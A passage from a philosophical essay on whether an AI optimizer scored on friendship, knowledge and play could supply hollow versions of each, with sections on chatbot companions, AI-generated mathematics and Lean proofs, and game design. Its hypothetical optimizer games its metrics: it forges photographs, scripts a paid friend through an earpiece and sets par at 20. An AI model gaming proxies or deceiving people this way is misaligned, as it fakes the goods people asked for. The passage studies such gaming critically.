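Other philosophers relax the conditions further. In *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It*, Ryland (2021) argues that friendship comes in degrees and that people could already be friends with social robots to some degree. She still requires mutual goodwill, and Lott and Hasselberger object that a robot designed not to harm people need not wish them well. In *Rejecting the appropriate sentimentality criterion*, Weijers and Munn argue that friends don't have to feel love or care, and need only positive intentions towards each other and mostly rewarding interactions. If chatbots can meet this standard, a company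 that closes a chatbot service might be "effectively killing some people's friends", and Weijers and Munn suggest it may have to warn or compensate those people.

Prvulovich objects that a kind nurse or teacher could meet the same standard without being anyone's friend. A looser definition wouldn't help the lonely man much either. If his chatbot counts as a friend only because the word now covers almost any pleasant acquaintance, their friendship is real but trivial.

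### Can anyone be a friend to a chatbot?

Lott and Hasselberger ask whether a person can care about a machine for its own sake. They imagine a heartless vet who looks after animals very well but only for the money, and who would kill them just as readily if that paid better. A friend, by contrast, has to value the other's good for its own sake, which makes sense only if the other has a good of its own.

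A camel eats, drinks and breathes to keep itself alive, and what counts as health for a camel doesn't depend on anyone's plans for it. A car can also be in good or bad condition, but only by the standard of what people want cars to do.

Lott and Hasselberger think chatbots are tools, like cars. They invent Lamentbot, a program that plays a person in despair so that therapists can practise responding to grief. Lamentbot works well when its character is miserable, and a virus that made it cheerful would break it. There is no actual sufferer for the therapist to help. Someone might reply that people love the character and not the software. Lott and Hasselberger answer that the character is also a tool, because companies design it to meet their customers' needs.

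Lott and Hasselberger use this argument against Nancy Jecker, who defends "e-friendships" in which a person feels affection for a robot that can't return it, and against Kate Darling, who compares robots with pets. They accept that people can be friends with animals. A dog may not understand much about its owner, but it has a good of its own.

The weak point is the inference that something made to serve a purpose has no good of its own. Breeders could make dogs gentler so that they are better company, and couples use IVF to have children they can love. Lott and Hasselberger mention both cases and reply that the results are living beings and not mere tools. But then a being made for a purpose can have a good of its own. If chatbots have none, the reason must be that they are not alive or that they cannot feel. Lott and Hasselberger limit their conclusion to existing systems, which seems wise.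 If a future machine could suffer, it would be hard to deny that things could go badly for it, whether or not it was alive.

### A companion with no mind

Suppose the optimizer gives the lonely man a companion that has no feelings or desires. The companion doesn't care about him, so they have no mutual goodwill to recognise. He can't care about it for its own sake either, unless he is mistaken about what it is. They can watch a film together only in the sense that it comments while he watches.

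The companion may do better on Cocking and Kennett's condition, since its suggestions might give its user a taste for opera, and it might be right when it calls him tenacious. But this kind of influence isn't enough for friendship, because a novel can also change how a reader sees himself without being his friend.

This friendship is counterfeit even if the man knows that his companion is simulated. In a doctoral thesis on friendship with robots, Hornsby distinguishes users who believe that a robot is their friend from users who only make believe that it is. Hornsby calls the believers delusional and compares the others to people playing a game. A man who only makes believe is not mistaken, but he would be if he counted the companion among his friends.

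A mindless companion could make a patient feel less lonely without reducing his social isolation. The blog Dance of Reason (2016) advises people who use robots in care to distinguish the two, especially when they make decisions for the patient. Someone who assesses the patient only by asking how he feels would miss the difference.

### A conscious companion made to love him

Now suppose that the companion is conscious and that its makers designed it to love the man who owns it. It cares about him and has a good of its own, so he can care about it in return. The worry is that it would have loved anyone who bought it.

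How much this matters depends on why friends love each other. Many philosophers think we care about friends at least partly because of good qualities we discover in them. If the companion loved the man before it met him, its love can't have begun as a response to his qualities. Marilyn Friedman thinks that caring about a friend gives the friend a value in our eyes that doesn't depend on merit. On this view, it is less strange that the companion already loved the man when it was delivered.

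Jennifer Whiting distinguishes the reasons for starting a friendship from the reasons for continuing it, which include the friends' history of concern for each other. Human friendships often start for poor reasons, such as sitting at adjacent desks. After ten years with the man, the companion could have much better reasons for loving him than the one its makers gave it.

A simulated companion can be a friend only if its design lets it act for reasons other than pleasing its user. A friend should normally step in when she sees you harming yourself, and friends influence each other's values. So it matters whether the companion can tell its user that he drinks too much, whether it cares about anything besides him, and whether it could come to love him less if he treated it badly. If all of this is true, it seems to be a real friend with an unusual origin.

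The minimal mind the optimizer bought earlier can only adore him. Its affection is real, so the relationship isn't counterfeit in the way the chatbot's is. It may be like friendship with a devoted dog. But the mind can't disagree with him or understand what he is going through, and if he has no other friends, it won't be much help when his mother dies.

The man could also be the false friend. If the companion is conscious and he treats it as an appliance bought for his own comfort, he has the same attitude to it as the vet has to the animals.

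He may be unable to tell whether his companion is conscious, since a mindless one could behave the same way. The scorer can't tell either, and awarding fractions of a friendship doesn't solve the problem. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that a certain chatbot is conscious and cares about its owner. If the optimizer buys a thousand of them, she might credit the man with 50 expected friendships. But all the chatbots have the same design, so probably either all of them care about him or none do. If so, there is a 95% chance that he has no friends among them.

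### A human friend with a script

The optimizer could avoid the question of machine consciousness by recruiting a person. Suppose it finds Ruth, who lives nearby and shares the man's interest in trains. If the optimizer only introduces them, and she likes him and keeps visiting, they are friends. People have always made friends through introductions, and a machine can introduce people as well as a person can.

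If the optimizer pays Ruth for each visit, she has an ulterior motive, though she may also be fond of the man. Lott and Hasselberger allow that someone's care can be weak or conditional without being counterfeit. Two tests are whether she would be upset if he fell ill and whether she would still ring him after the payments stopped. If she fails both, he is in the same position as the deceived businessman.

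Suppose instead that Ruth really is fond of the man, but the optimizer tells her what to say through an earpiece. Unlike the chatbot, she cares about him, as he does about her, but he hardly knows her. The jokes he likes are not hers, and the advice she gives him about his brother comes from the software. He has the best chance of getting to know her through the signs that Cocking and Matthews describe, because her blushes and badly timed laughs are her own.

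If Ruth asked a chatbot to help her word one letter of condolence to a friend, nobody would call the friendship false. But the more the chatbot writes for her, the less intimate the friendship is, and if it writes everything, the friendship may be worth very little even though she means him well.

Whether the machine is conscious makes no difference to Ruth's feelings, but it might affect who the man's friend is. If the machine understood him and cared about him, much of what he valued in Ruth's company would come from the machine. Prvulovich says that Munn and Weijers's account allows for friendship with someone you have mistaken for somebody else, as long as you have good intentions towards the one you are actually dealing with, and considers this a reason to reject the account. It does seem odd to say that the man has a friend he has never heard of.

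A scorer with access to the optimizer's payments and its messages to the earpiece could find out how much of Ruth's friendship with the man the optimizer had bought or scripted. The scorer has no comparable way to find out whether a chatbot feels anything for him.

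## When is knowledge too trivial to be worth having?

A scorer can check knowledge more easily than friendship. She can't tell whether a chatbot cares about its owner, but she can ask the woman who memorised a million digits of pi for any of them and look up the answer. The woman's beliefs about the digits are true and she has good grounds for them, so they are knowledge, but they are hardly worth having.

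In his essay "For the Love of Truth?" (2001), the philosopher Ernest Sosa gave a well-known example of someone at the beach who scoops up a handful of sand and counts the grains. She learns something nobody knew before, but few people would think she had gained anything by it. In *Truth and epistemology*, Jeremy Fantl describes the dilemma that seems to have motivated Sosa. An account of why truth matters should explain why we judge beliefs by whether they are true, without implying that anyone ought to learn the first telephone number on page 356 of the phone book.

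*Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry* (Treanor 2012) collects similar remarks from other philosophers. William Alston said that if we only wanted to multiply truths, we could do no better than memorise telephone directories, so he limited the goal to matters "of interest or importance to us". Susan Haack noted that truths are much easier to get if you don't mind trivial ones. An optimizer rewarded for truth alone would therefore collect trivial truths.

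Hooker's "knowledge of important matters" contains a similar restriction but leaves open what makes a matter important. Importance can't depend on the fact alone, because the number on page 356 might be worth a great deal to a man who has spent years looking for the sister it belongs to.

### Reach and explanation

Hooker takes his preference for broad, explanatory knowledge from Hurka. The law of gravitation applies to every pair of bodies and helps to explain tides, orbits and dropped cups. Nobody can work out even the next digit of pi from the ten-thousandth. So on this view, knowing the law is worth more than knowing any single digit, and it is worth more than knowing a million digits if breadth counts for enough.

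Under Hooker's exception for self-knowledge, a woman who realises that she interrupts everyone may gain more than she would by learning a general truth of biology. If she then discovers that everyone else interrupts too, she gains still more. Hooker therefore values knowledge both for how widely it applies and for how closely it concerns the knower, but he has no way to weigh one against the other.

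An optimizer could score well on reach and explanation without teaching anyone about the real world. It could invent a toy world, a grid of coloured squares that change according to three rules, and teach them to the woman. The rules hold everywhere on the grid and explain thousands of patterns, such as why red spirals always die out. She would reason much as a physicist does, but about a world that matters to no one. She could master a toy world in a day, whereas physics takes years, and software could invent a new one for every day of her life.

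The scorer might count only laws of the actual world, but that would exclude much of pure mathematics, at least until somebody found a use for it. She might instead require a toy world to help explain something outside itself. John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells with a few simple rules, would pass, because people learned from it how complicated behaviour can come from simple causes. But the optimizer could then build a thousand toy worlds whose rules help explain one another, without any of them mattering to anyone. The scorer would therefore have to require that the explanations extend to something somebody already cares about.

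### Curiosity

Perhaps knowledge has worth because we care about it. Sosa observed that the number of grains of sand wouldn't interest most of us. On a simple version of this view, a truth is worth having if it answers a question you are curious about. The million digits would then be worthless to a woman who finds them boring, while the law of gravitation would be worth knowing if she has ever wondered why the moon stays up.

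If knowledge is valuable to the extent that the knower wants it, Rawls's grass-counter gets full credit, because she badly wants to know how many blades there are. People get no credit for unwelcome truths, such as the discovery that they interrupt everyone. Curiosity is also easy to produce. Instead of teaching someone physics, an optimizer could make them curious about phone numbers by turning the telephone directory into a quiz with streaks and prizes.

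Alston's phrase "interest or importance" would cover the unwelcome truths, since they can be important without being interesting. But the scorer would need a separate account of importance, and "important" may be no easier to define than "friend".

### How much truth is in a sentence?

Treanor thinks the problem may rest on a mistake about quantity. He imagines two doors. Behind one is the distance between two grains of sand, and behind the other is the fact that stars form when massive clouds of molecular hydrogen collapse under gravity. Anyone inquiring into the world would choose the fact about stars, and philosophers usually conclude that they want something besides truth.

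Treanor replies that she may simply want more truth. If you know that Affan has a daughter and a son, you know more than someone who knows only about the daughter. The sentence about stars also combines several truths, including that stars form and that they form from clouds, though it doesn't contain the word "and". Bertrand Russell pointed out that even "Socrates is dead" makes two statements, that Socrates was alive and that he now isn't. Treanor compares counting sentences to measuring whisky by the number of swigs.

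If Treanor is right, the scorer may not need the word "important". She can measure how much truth each person knows, and the law should score higher than the digits because it contains more truth. But his argument only shows that counting sentences is a bad measure. The scorer still needs a better one, and the obvious candidates have trouble with the woman's digits or the telephone directory.

One possible measure of knowledge is the space it would take up on a computer. A million decimal digits of pi need about 415 kilobytes, while the law of gravitation fits on one line, so the digits would count as far more knowledge. A fairer measure would allow compression. The digits would then shrink to almost nothing, because a few lines of code can calculate them. But a telephone directory would hardly shrink at all, because no rule generates its numbers, so it would still count as more knowledge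 than the law.

Counting consequences would favour the law, which has one for every pair of bodies in the universe, but it would also favour the toy world, and the optimizer could raise the score by enlarging the grid. In other work, Treanor favours a measure based on similarity instead of a count of truths. The scorer might then ask how closely a person's picture of the world resembles it, but she would have to decide which resemblances matter most.

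Treanor is also writing about the aim of inquiry, whereas the scorer wants to know what makes a life go better. The reason her father left may be the most valuable thing a woman ever learns, though it is of no scientific interest.

### Right by luck

Hooker's sleuth was wrong about her case. Suppose instead that she relies on a diary in which a neighbour confesses. The neighbour did commit the crime, but the diary is a forgery by a prankster who didn't know who was guilty. She has good reasons for her belief, but it is true by luck. Philosophers call such stories Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who argued in 1963 that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge.

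Sosa holds that knowledge is true belief that comes from the knower's own competence. In *Sosa's Virtue Epistemology*, Kvanvig (2010) argues that this theory fails to handle variations on two standard examples acceptably. In one, someone drives through an area full of fake barn fronts and happens to look at the only real barn. In the other, you see Tom Grabit steal a library book, unaware that his mother has told people his nonexistent twin brother did it. Kvanvig also argues that theories of this kind don't completely explain why knowledge is valuable.

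Plato asked what knowledge adds to true belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* recounts Socrates' point that a true belief about the way to Larissa will get you there as well as knowledge will. Plato's answer was that knowledge is tied down, like the mythical statues of Daedalus, which were so lifelike that they needed tethers. The sleuth's belief is not tied down, so if an expert tells her that the diary is a forgery, she will probably give up a belief that happens to be true.

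Her loss seems smaller than in Hooker's story, where she dies believing something false. But an optimizer could give her many beliefs that are true only by luck. For example, it could show her a forged photograph of a real event, which costs less than sending a photographer. She would just as readily believe a forged photograph of something that never happened. A scorer who checks only that her beliefs are true and that she can cite evidence for them won't notice the problem.

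In *Why Knowledge Matters*, Millar (2011) argues that an inquiry fully succeeds only when you know the answer and know how you know it. Otherwise you can't vouch for the answer. A woman whose evidence is all forged can't vouch for any of her beliefs, even the true ones.

### Being told and understanding

You can also know something without understanding it. If a good mechanic tells you that your car won't start because the alternator has failed, you know what is wrong with it. You may still have no idea what an alternator does, or whether a new battery would help. The mechanic can answer both questions, and others she has never been asked. The ability to handle new cases is a good sign of understanding, and you don't get it from one sentence of testimony, however reliable the speaker.

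Thurston called the transfer of understanding between people "hard and tricky" in his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*. He listed seven ways to think about the derivative of a function, including the slope of its graph and the speed of an object at a single instant, and remembered absorbing each as something new. A student who had learned only the symbolic rules could answer many exam questions correctly with a fraction of Thurston's understanding.

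Thurston also noticed that people new to computers might print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they didn't want the printout. They had wanted to understand something, and a list of answers didn't help.

Most of what anyone knows comes from testimony, and some of it, such as your own date of birth, is worth having without any deeper understanding. So knowledge without understanding can still be genuine knowledge, and it is counterfeit only when someone passes it off as understanding, perhaps to herself. If the score rewards correct answers, an optimizer will supply testimony, because a sentence takes almost no effort to produce, while understanding can take a person months.

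### The 722 manuscripts

In research mathematics, the person who proved a theorem could usually explain why it was true, but AI has made it much easier to get a proof without an explanation.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

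About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language, explains that if the code compiles, it proves the statement in the code, which may not be the statement in the paper.

Xena's example is a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The code compiles and looks right, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, but a different mistake could make a statement too easy to prove, and the computer would accept the proof.

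The release has Lean code for 290 theorems, but in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers is about Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, and its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, and Xena has no reason to think the papers would fail further tests. Still, counting every paper with Lean code as a checked theorem would overcount by about 15%.

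A much better-known result came in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that he posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean. Reading the Lean at one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take sixteen years.

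*Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) describes how mathematicians instead checked the proof with software that Breitner had just written, which comes with a formal proof of its own correctness. They have excellent evidence that the hypothesis is true, but those who have only seen the result of the check know this the way you know about the alternator.

### Was understanding the point?

Some mathematicians think a proved result is a gain no matter who understands it. András Juhász of Oxford argues for this in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He imagines cancer researchers who could find a cure in a few weeks with AI but think the human process of running experiments is what really matters. He says that keeping AI away from mathematical problems is just as hard to defend if those problems matter to the public, and that if they don't, it is unclear why anyone should work on them.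 He compares the defenders of slow human discovery to a coachman who sees the first cars and insists that the real goal of travel was the journey.

Hart (2026), in *Reports of my death have been exaggerated*, says that a helicopter can get you up a mountain faster, but people don't climb mountains just to stand at the top. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, say that knowledge "isn't worth having until it contributes to our understanding". Their example is Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which runs to 13 million lines and took 11 days. Nobody seriously doubted the theorem, so the code would be valuable only if people used it to do more mathematics. Avigad and colleagues think it probably has little lasting value. They praise other work by AI companies, such as OpenAI's on the unit distance conjecture, because mathematicians then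 built on it.

Some mathematicians valued understanding before machines began to outdo them at proofs, but others may have come to value it only then. In 1994, Thurston discussed the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem, which used a massive computation. He thought it had little to do with doubts about the proof and arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true. Hart is amused by the number of recent converts to this view. She quotes G. H. Hardy, who took the opposite view in 1940 and called exposition "work for second-rate minds", and she says that most mathematics departments agreed with Hardy twenty years ago.

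Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, takes a middle position. He says knowing a statement is true can be enormously valuable even if the proof isn't illuminating. But if an AI settled a question that had bothered him for years and he still couldn't see what made the answer true, he would consider the work unfinished.

Idrissi's view seems the best fit for a list of goods. Juhász's cancer example is about the usefulness of results, and a cure works whether or not the patient understands it. To belong on the list, knowledge has to be part of somebody's life. Someone who reads in the news that the Riemann hypothesis is true gains one fact that many mathematicians already believed, far less than a mathematician gains by spending two years finding out why it is true. Juhász himself notes that a readable proof gives people new techniques to study, but Avigad and colleagues found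 most of the write-ups in OpenAI's October release impenetrable.

Publishing a result can even make it less likely that anyone will work to understand it. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes announcing what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk. He never wrote out the proof and hoped a younger mathematician would. He now thinks that claiming the result removed the incentive to do so. OpenAI says it will fund workshops and conferences on understanding major results by AI, which may help with some of the papers.

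### Testing for understanding

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, explains why proofs increasingly come without understanding. Solving problems used to produce new techniques and better theories and to train students, so mathematicians could use it as a proxy for these other goals. Once AI systems optimise for solving problems, they may do so without advancing the other goals.

Tao starts with the goal of solving as many open problems as possible, which resembles the checklist model of progress described in Kasirzadeh's *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (2026). He revises the goal each time he finds a bad way to meet it. The first version rewards wrong proofs, so he adds that someone must verify them. The second allows verified proofs that nobody understands, so he adds clear exposition. But AI can polish a proof until the hard steps read as smoothly as the routine ones,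 and readers can no longer use awkward passages to judge where to slow down.

So Tao's final requirement is that other mathematicians digest the result, accept it and work it into the standard theory of their field. This may be the hardest requirement for a hollow instance to meet, because the authors and their tools can't meet it by themselves. Meeting it also takes time, and Tao expects proofs to pile up faster than people can digest them.

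In the meantime, he suggests that nobody should publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would regard a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted a similar rule for 2027. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers say that AI makes it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. The previous two conferences each had about 800 submissions. The public list for this one has 1,665, even though the organisers limited each author to five papers.

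Every submission needs a video of an author explaining the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for 20 to 30 minutes, with the speaker visible. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but must give the talk themselves, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

The video is only indirect evidence that an author understands the paper. An author could memorise an explanation, as the woman memorised pi, though many who tried would probably come to understand the paper in the process. The organisers were worried about speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own results, but a reviewer can't interrupt a recording to ask what happens if one of the assumptions fails.

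## When is play empty?

A conference can test an author's understanding of a proof by asking for an explanation, but play has no comparable test. If a woman enjoys spending her evenings on a game she cannot lose, it isn't obvious what she is missing.

Finnis put play on his list because he thought anyone can see the value of a performance that has no purpose beyond itself. Tollefsen quotes Finnis's remark that "a certain sort of morality" may overlook this value, though an anthropologist would not. Finnis cited the historian Johan Huizinga, who described play as a free activity outside ordinary life that absorbs the player completely, brings no profit, and keeps to its own rules, time and place.

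Play is usually pleasant, but an activity can be pleasant without being play. Ridge (2021), in *Games and the Good Life*, gives the example of riding a roller coaster, which people do for fun while just sitting there. He defines play as unscripted activity that someone engages in for the fun of it. By this definition, a child frolicking on a hill is playing, even though there is no game, while a jaded footballer who takes part in a match only for his wages is not.

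Achievement also differs from play, because it requires success at something hard. The child on the hill hasn't succeeded at anything, and her afternoon seems no worse for it. If so, play belongs on the list in its own right.

### What it takes to play a game

Ludwig Wittgenstein used "game" as his main example of a word that nobody can define by necessary and sufficient conditions. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined it anyway in *The Grasshopper* (1978). On his definition, someone plays a game when she tries to bring about a particular state of affairs using only the means that the rules allow. The rules must forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones, and she must accept them only because they make the activity possible. He summarised this as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

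In *Games and the Good*, the philosophers Hurka and Tasioulas debate why games are worth playing, and Hurka begins by applying the definition to golf. The goal is to get a ball into a hole in the ground, which a person could want and achieve without having heard of golf. The easiest way would be to carry the ball down the fairway and drop it in, but the rules require the golfer to use clubs and play the ball where it lies. She accepts this restriction because otherwise she wouldn't be playing golf. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine also uses an inefficient method, but he isn't playing a game, since he would much rather have the machine.

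An optimizer looks for efficient means, so it would be bad at helping a golfer play. If it were scored on the number of balls in holes, it would carry the balls to the holes and leave the golfer with nothing to do. If it were scored on the number of rounds she completed under par, it could let her play by the usual rules and set par at 20 for every hole.

Tasioulas thinks Suits's definition covers too much. A state that punishes criminals to prevent crime forbids itself to punish the innocent, even though doing so would be efficient, yet it isn't playing a game. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen thinks the definition also leaves out games of make-believe, which may have no obstacles, but he keeps it as a description of one kind of play.

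### Difficulty or struggle

Getting a ball into a hole is worth nothing in itself, so if golf is worth playing, its value must come from how golfers do it. Hurka thinks it comes mostly from difficulty. He sees little value in playing rock, paper, scissors because it isn't hard, even with a rule against waiting to see your opponent's hand.

He offers a deliberately artificial model of how much an achievement is worth. Each goal that a person achieves without relying on luck counts for 1, plus 1 for every other goal she achieved as a means to it. Suppose a chess player wins by capturing a rook and exposing the enemy king, and brings about each of these through two smaller manoeuvres. The manoeuvres count for 1 each, the two middle goals for 3 each, and the win for 7:

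(4 × 1) + (2 × 3) + 7 = 17

Seven unconnected successes would count for only 7. Hurka adds that loving a game for its difficulty is a further good. He says playing in this spirit would not appear on a list of basic goods, because it combines two goods that are more basic.

Nguyen (2019) thinks many players care more about the struggle than about success. In *Games and the Art of Agency*, he describes playing racquetball with his wife and imagines a professional offering free lessons to him alone. If he wanted to win as often as possible, he would accept. But he might reasonably refuse, because the lessons would make their games one-sided and spoil them.

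Players like this take up a goal temporarily. On a board game night, friends may care intensely about who has the most green tokens, then put them all in a plastic bag and stop caring. Nguyen thinks such players often gain an aesthetic experience of their own activity. One example is a climber's experience of having abilities only just equal to the rock, which he calls a harmony between self and challenge.

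Hurka and Nguyen disagree about easy play. Hurka (2021) objects in *How Much Are Games Like Art?* that this harmony is "far too promiscuously available". A novice at his limit on an easy climb has as much of it as an expert at hers on a very hard one. Improving wouldn't give the novice any more of it, so he would have no reason to practise. Nguyen accepts in *Defending Games* that a struggling novice can have a more valuable inner experience than an expert who moves automatically, even if spectators would rather watch the expert. He also finds a kind of grace in doing something effortlessly.

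Hurka's and Nguyen's accounts also differ over silly games. Players of Twister try to keep their balance in tangled positions, and the funniest part is when they all collapse. On Hurka's account, playing has little value because even winning is not much of an achievement. Nguyen's account explains why players have to try to stay up in order to enjoy falling down.

Repetitive games are awkward for Hurka's view. Tasioulas imagines Joe, who, like Rawls's grass-counter, counts blades of grass, and who makes a game of it on lawn after lawn. Joe counts by hand for twelve hours a day, fasts every other day and remembers the totals. Ridge reports that Tasioulas concludes that overcoming difficulty has value only if the activity is also valuable in some other way, which in games is typically play itself.

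Hurka had suggested dealing with Joe by denying much value to achievements whose parts are all of the same repetitive type. That seems fair, but it doesn't explain why people judge equally difficult games so differently. Nguyen cites a critic who gave two very hard board games about railway investment 9.5 and 3.5 out of 10, though they are about equally difficult. Climbing guidebooks often rate a route's quality separately from its difficulty.

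### Four suspicious games

The woman can't lose her game because it weakens her opponents whenever she falls behind. On Hurka's account, her wins are worth very little, because she would have won however she played. Nguyen's verdict seems to depend on whether she knows she can't lose. If she does, she has no struggle to become absorbed in, but if she doesn't, she may be gripped by the game every evening.

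Hurka uses Nozick's experience machine to make a similar point. The machine could give a man sitting motionless every sensation of a difficult climb, including the elegance of his own movements. If the value of climbing lay mainly in such experiences, his afternoon would be worth about as much as a real climber's. Nguyen could reply that players appreciate a real fit between their abilities and a challenge, and that the machine and the woman's software both fake that fit. He probably needs this reply, but it implies that the experience alone is not enough.

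An idle game earns points by itself, even while its owner sleeps. In the purest version, the owner only checks the total. Hurka would find no achievement in this, and Nguyen would find no struggle. By Suits's definition, the owner isn't playing a game, because she isn't attempting anything. This is counterfeit play, closer to watching an aquarium. Most real idle games let owners choose how to spend the points, and owners who make those choices are playing to that extent.

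A third game is harder to fault. Its software measures the woman's reactions every second and adjusts the difficulty so that she can always just cope, and she never wants to stop. By the standard of harmony, this might be the best game ever made. Hurka can't simply dismiss it, since he says that someone at the limit of her abilities is doing the most difficult thing she can. He would want to know whether she improves. She has achieved a great deal if, after a thousand hours, she can do things that few other people can, but little if the software has kept her comfortable as a beginner, even though she would feel equally stretched in both cases.

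Nguyen also has reason to object, because he values the experience of growing into a challenge, from ineptitude to barely managing to breezing through, and this game never lets her breeze through anything. He also tells of a ten-year-old who was beating his father at Monopoly and enjoying it so much that whenever his father was about to lose, the boy gave him cash to keep the game going. Nguyen thinks the story is funny because the boy has missed something essential about games, which is that players have to pursue the win as if it mattered for itself. The designers of the third game and the makers of some slot machines and mobile games have made the same mistake on purpose.

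Much of her play could still be genuine, but it leaves no time for her friends. A scorer who checked only whether each hour was good play would miss this problem.

Lastly, suppose the optimizer finds the best evening of chess the woman ever had and repeats it forever, erasing her memory each time so that she has to find the winning moves again. If she remembered them, she would have nothing left to solve, and the repeats would be empty under both accounts. Because she doesn't, each game is as hard as the first and feels as good, so no single evening is empty under either account.

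Hurka's model gives each evening 17 points, and a million evenings 17 million, unless he discounts repetition between games as well as within them. The model does favour games that build towards a further goal. If two such games were the means to winning a match, the match would count for 15 points (1 for itself and 1 for each of the 14 goals below it), and the total would be 49 instead of 34. Nguyen can add that games let people try many ways of acting, whereas this player only ever tries one. These replies make the endless evening worse than a varied life, whether or not novelty is a separate good, but they don't make it worthless.

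### When the score takes over

Those games were suspicious because of their design. A well-designed game can also become empty because the player changes. Nguyen calls this change value capture. *Value Capture in Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026) quotes his latest account of it, from an interview about his book *The Score*. A person has values that are "rich and subtle", or becoming so. She then enters a setting that presents a simplified version of them, typically a number, and "the simplified version takes over".

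Nguyen went into philosophy because he loved questions about things like the meaning of life. In graduate school he learned that philosophers rank journals and departments. He became obsessed with moving up the rankings, and found he was writing philosophy that bored him.

In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a couple on a long European holiday who refused to go to the opera with a friend because they wouldn't take enough steps there to meet their Fitbit goals. Someone can wear a step counter without value capture if she uses steps as a proxy for health. She might aim at a number of steps for a few months, ask herself whether she feels any better, and drop the target if she doesn't. Value capture begins when she lets the count settle what she does. She may not notice, because she can still say that she values health while judging each day by its steps.

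The friends who put away their green tokens have escaped value capture, since they cared about the tokens only during the game. Suppose a chess player took up the game because she loved surprising combinations, but now avoids interesting opponents to protect her rating. She still cares about the points after the game ends. Something similar happened to Nguyen as a climber. He was miserable when he tried to advance up the scale of difficulty, and began to flourish when he looked for elegant climbs instead. The harder climbs don't sound like better play, though Hurka could say they were still greater achievements.

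Value capture also deprives a scorer of a useful check, the player's complaints. A player can normally complain when a game rewards something other than what she came for, but once she wants whatever it rewards, she will report that all is well. In Audible's interview *Once you know "The Score," you'll see it everywhere*, Nguyen says he worries that people stop choosing their own scoring systems and let large institutions set them.

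### A moralist's label?

Perhaps we shouldn't sort play into full and empty at all. Tasioulas accuses Hurka of defending games in the spirit of the work ethic. A pensioner at her weekly bingo isn't trying to achieve anything, and part of the appeal of a game of chance is the thrill of surrendering to fate. Ridge adds that if you ask people who love chess why they play, they will talk about its beauty or its history, and are unlikely to say they wanted to achieve something.

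This seems right about bingo. People don't have to get better at it to justify an evening of it, and a tired nurse who spends half an hour on a game that can't be lost isn't being foolish. Hurka (2019) himself says that achievement is only one human good, alongside pleasure, understanding and love.

But the objection is no defense of the idle game, because its owner isn't playing. Nor does it defend the unlosable game if the woman playing it would lose interest on learning how the software works, since the complaint would then be her own and not a moralist's.

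It also matters how much of a life play takes up. Suits imagined a Utopia where nothing is scarce and computers hold all knowledge, and argued that playing games would be the only thing left worth doing for its own sake. Hurka disagrees, and he also thinks such a place would lack the good of feeding or curing anyone. But if Suits is even partly right, the difference between chess and a game no one can lose would matter far more for the people who lived there than it does for the nurse after work.

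## Can friendship, knowledge and play be defined so that hollow cases are excluded?

Critics of Suits's definition of a game say it includes things that aren't games and excludes some that are. Definitions of knowledge have had similar problems since Gettier. These failures don't prove that nobody will ever succeed, but philosophers have also given two general reasons to expect difficulty. The first applies to almost every word for things in the world, and the second to words that praise or condemn.

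### A friend who disappears

In his 1945 paper "Verifiability", the Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann imagined a case in which you see a friend a little way off. You walk over to shake his hand, but he vanishes, so you decide that he was a delusion. A few seconds later he is back, and you can grasp his hand. Zeifert (2020), in *Rethinking Hart*, quotes Waismann's closing question, "What then?" You could say that your friend was there all along, or that he stopped existing for a moment. People learn to talk about each other in a world where nobody vanishes, so they have not learned which to say.

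Waismann called this feature of words open texture. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts 2019) defines it exactly. A word has open texture if there could be a case in which neither the word's established use nor any other fact determines whether it applies. More evidence would not help, because someone who had filmed the disappearance from every angle would still have to decide whether to apply the word.

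Waismann's puzzle is about whether a man is there, but the word "friend" also has open texture. Suppose the lonely man has a conscious companion that has grown fond of him over ten years, for good reasons. One night its makers copy it until there are a thousand, each of which remembers the ten years and would be upset if he fell ill. Requiring mutual care, shared activity and intimacy doesn't settle whether the scorer should count 1 friend or 1,000 the next morning, because those conditions suit friends gained one at a time.

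Shapiro and Roberts discuss a less exotic example from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. People used to be able to assume that the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. Once medicine made it possible for these to be different women, it became fruitless to ask which was the "real" mother. People could also once assume that anyone who remembered their birthday and asked about their day had a mind, but chatbots now do these things without one. Speakers can respond to such a change by deciding how to apply the old word, letting it have two senses, or coining new terms such as "gestational mother". "AI companion" may be one such term.

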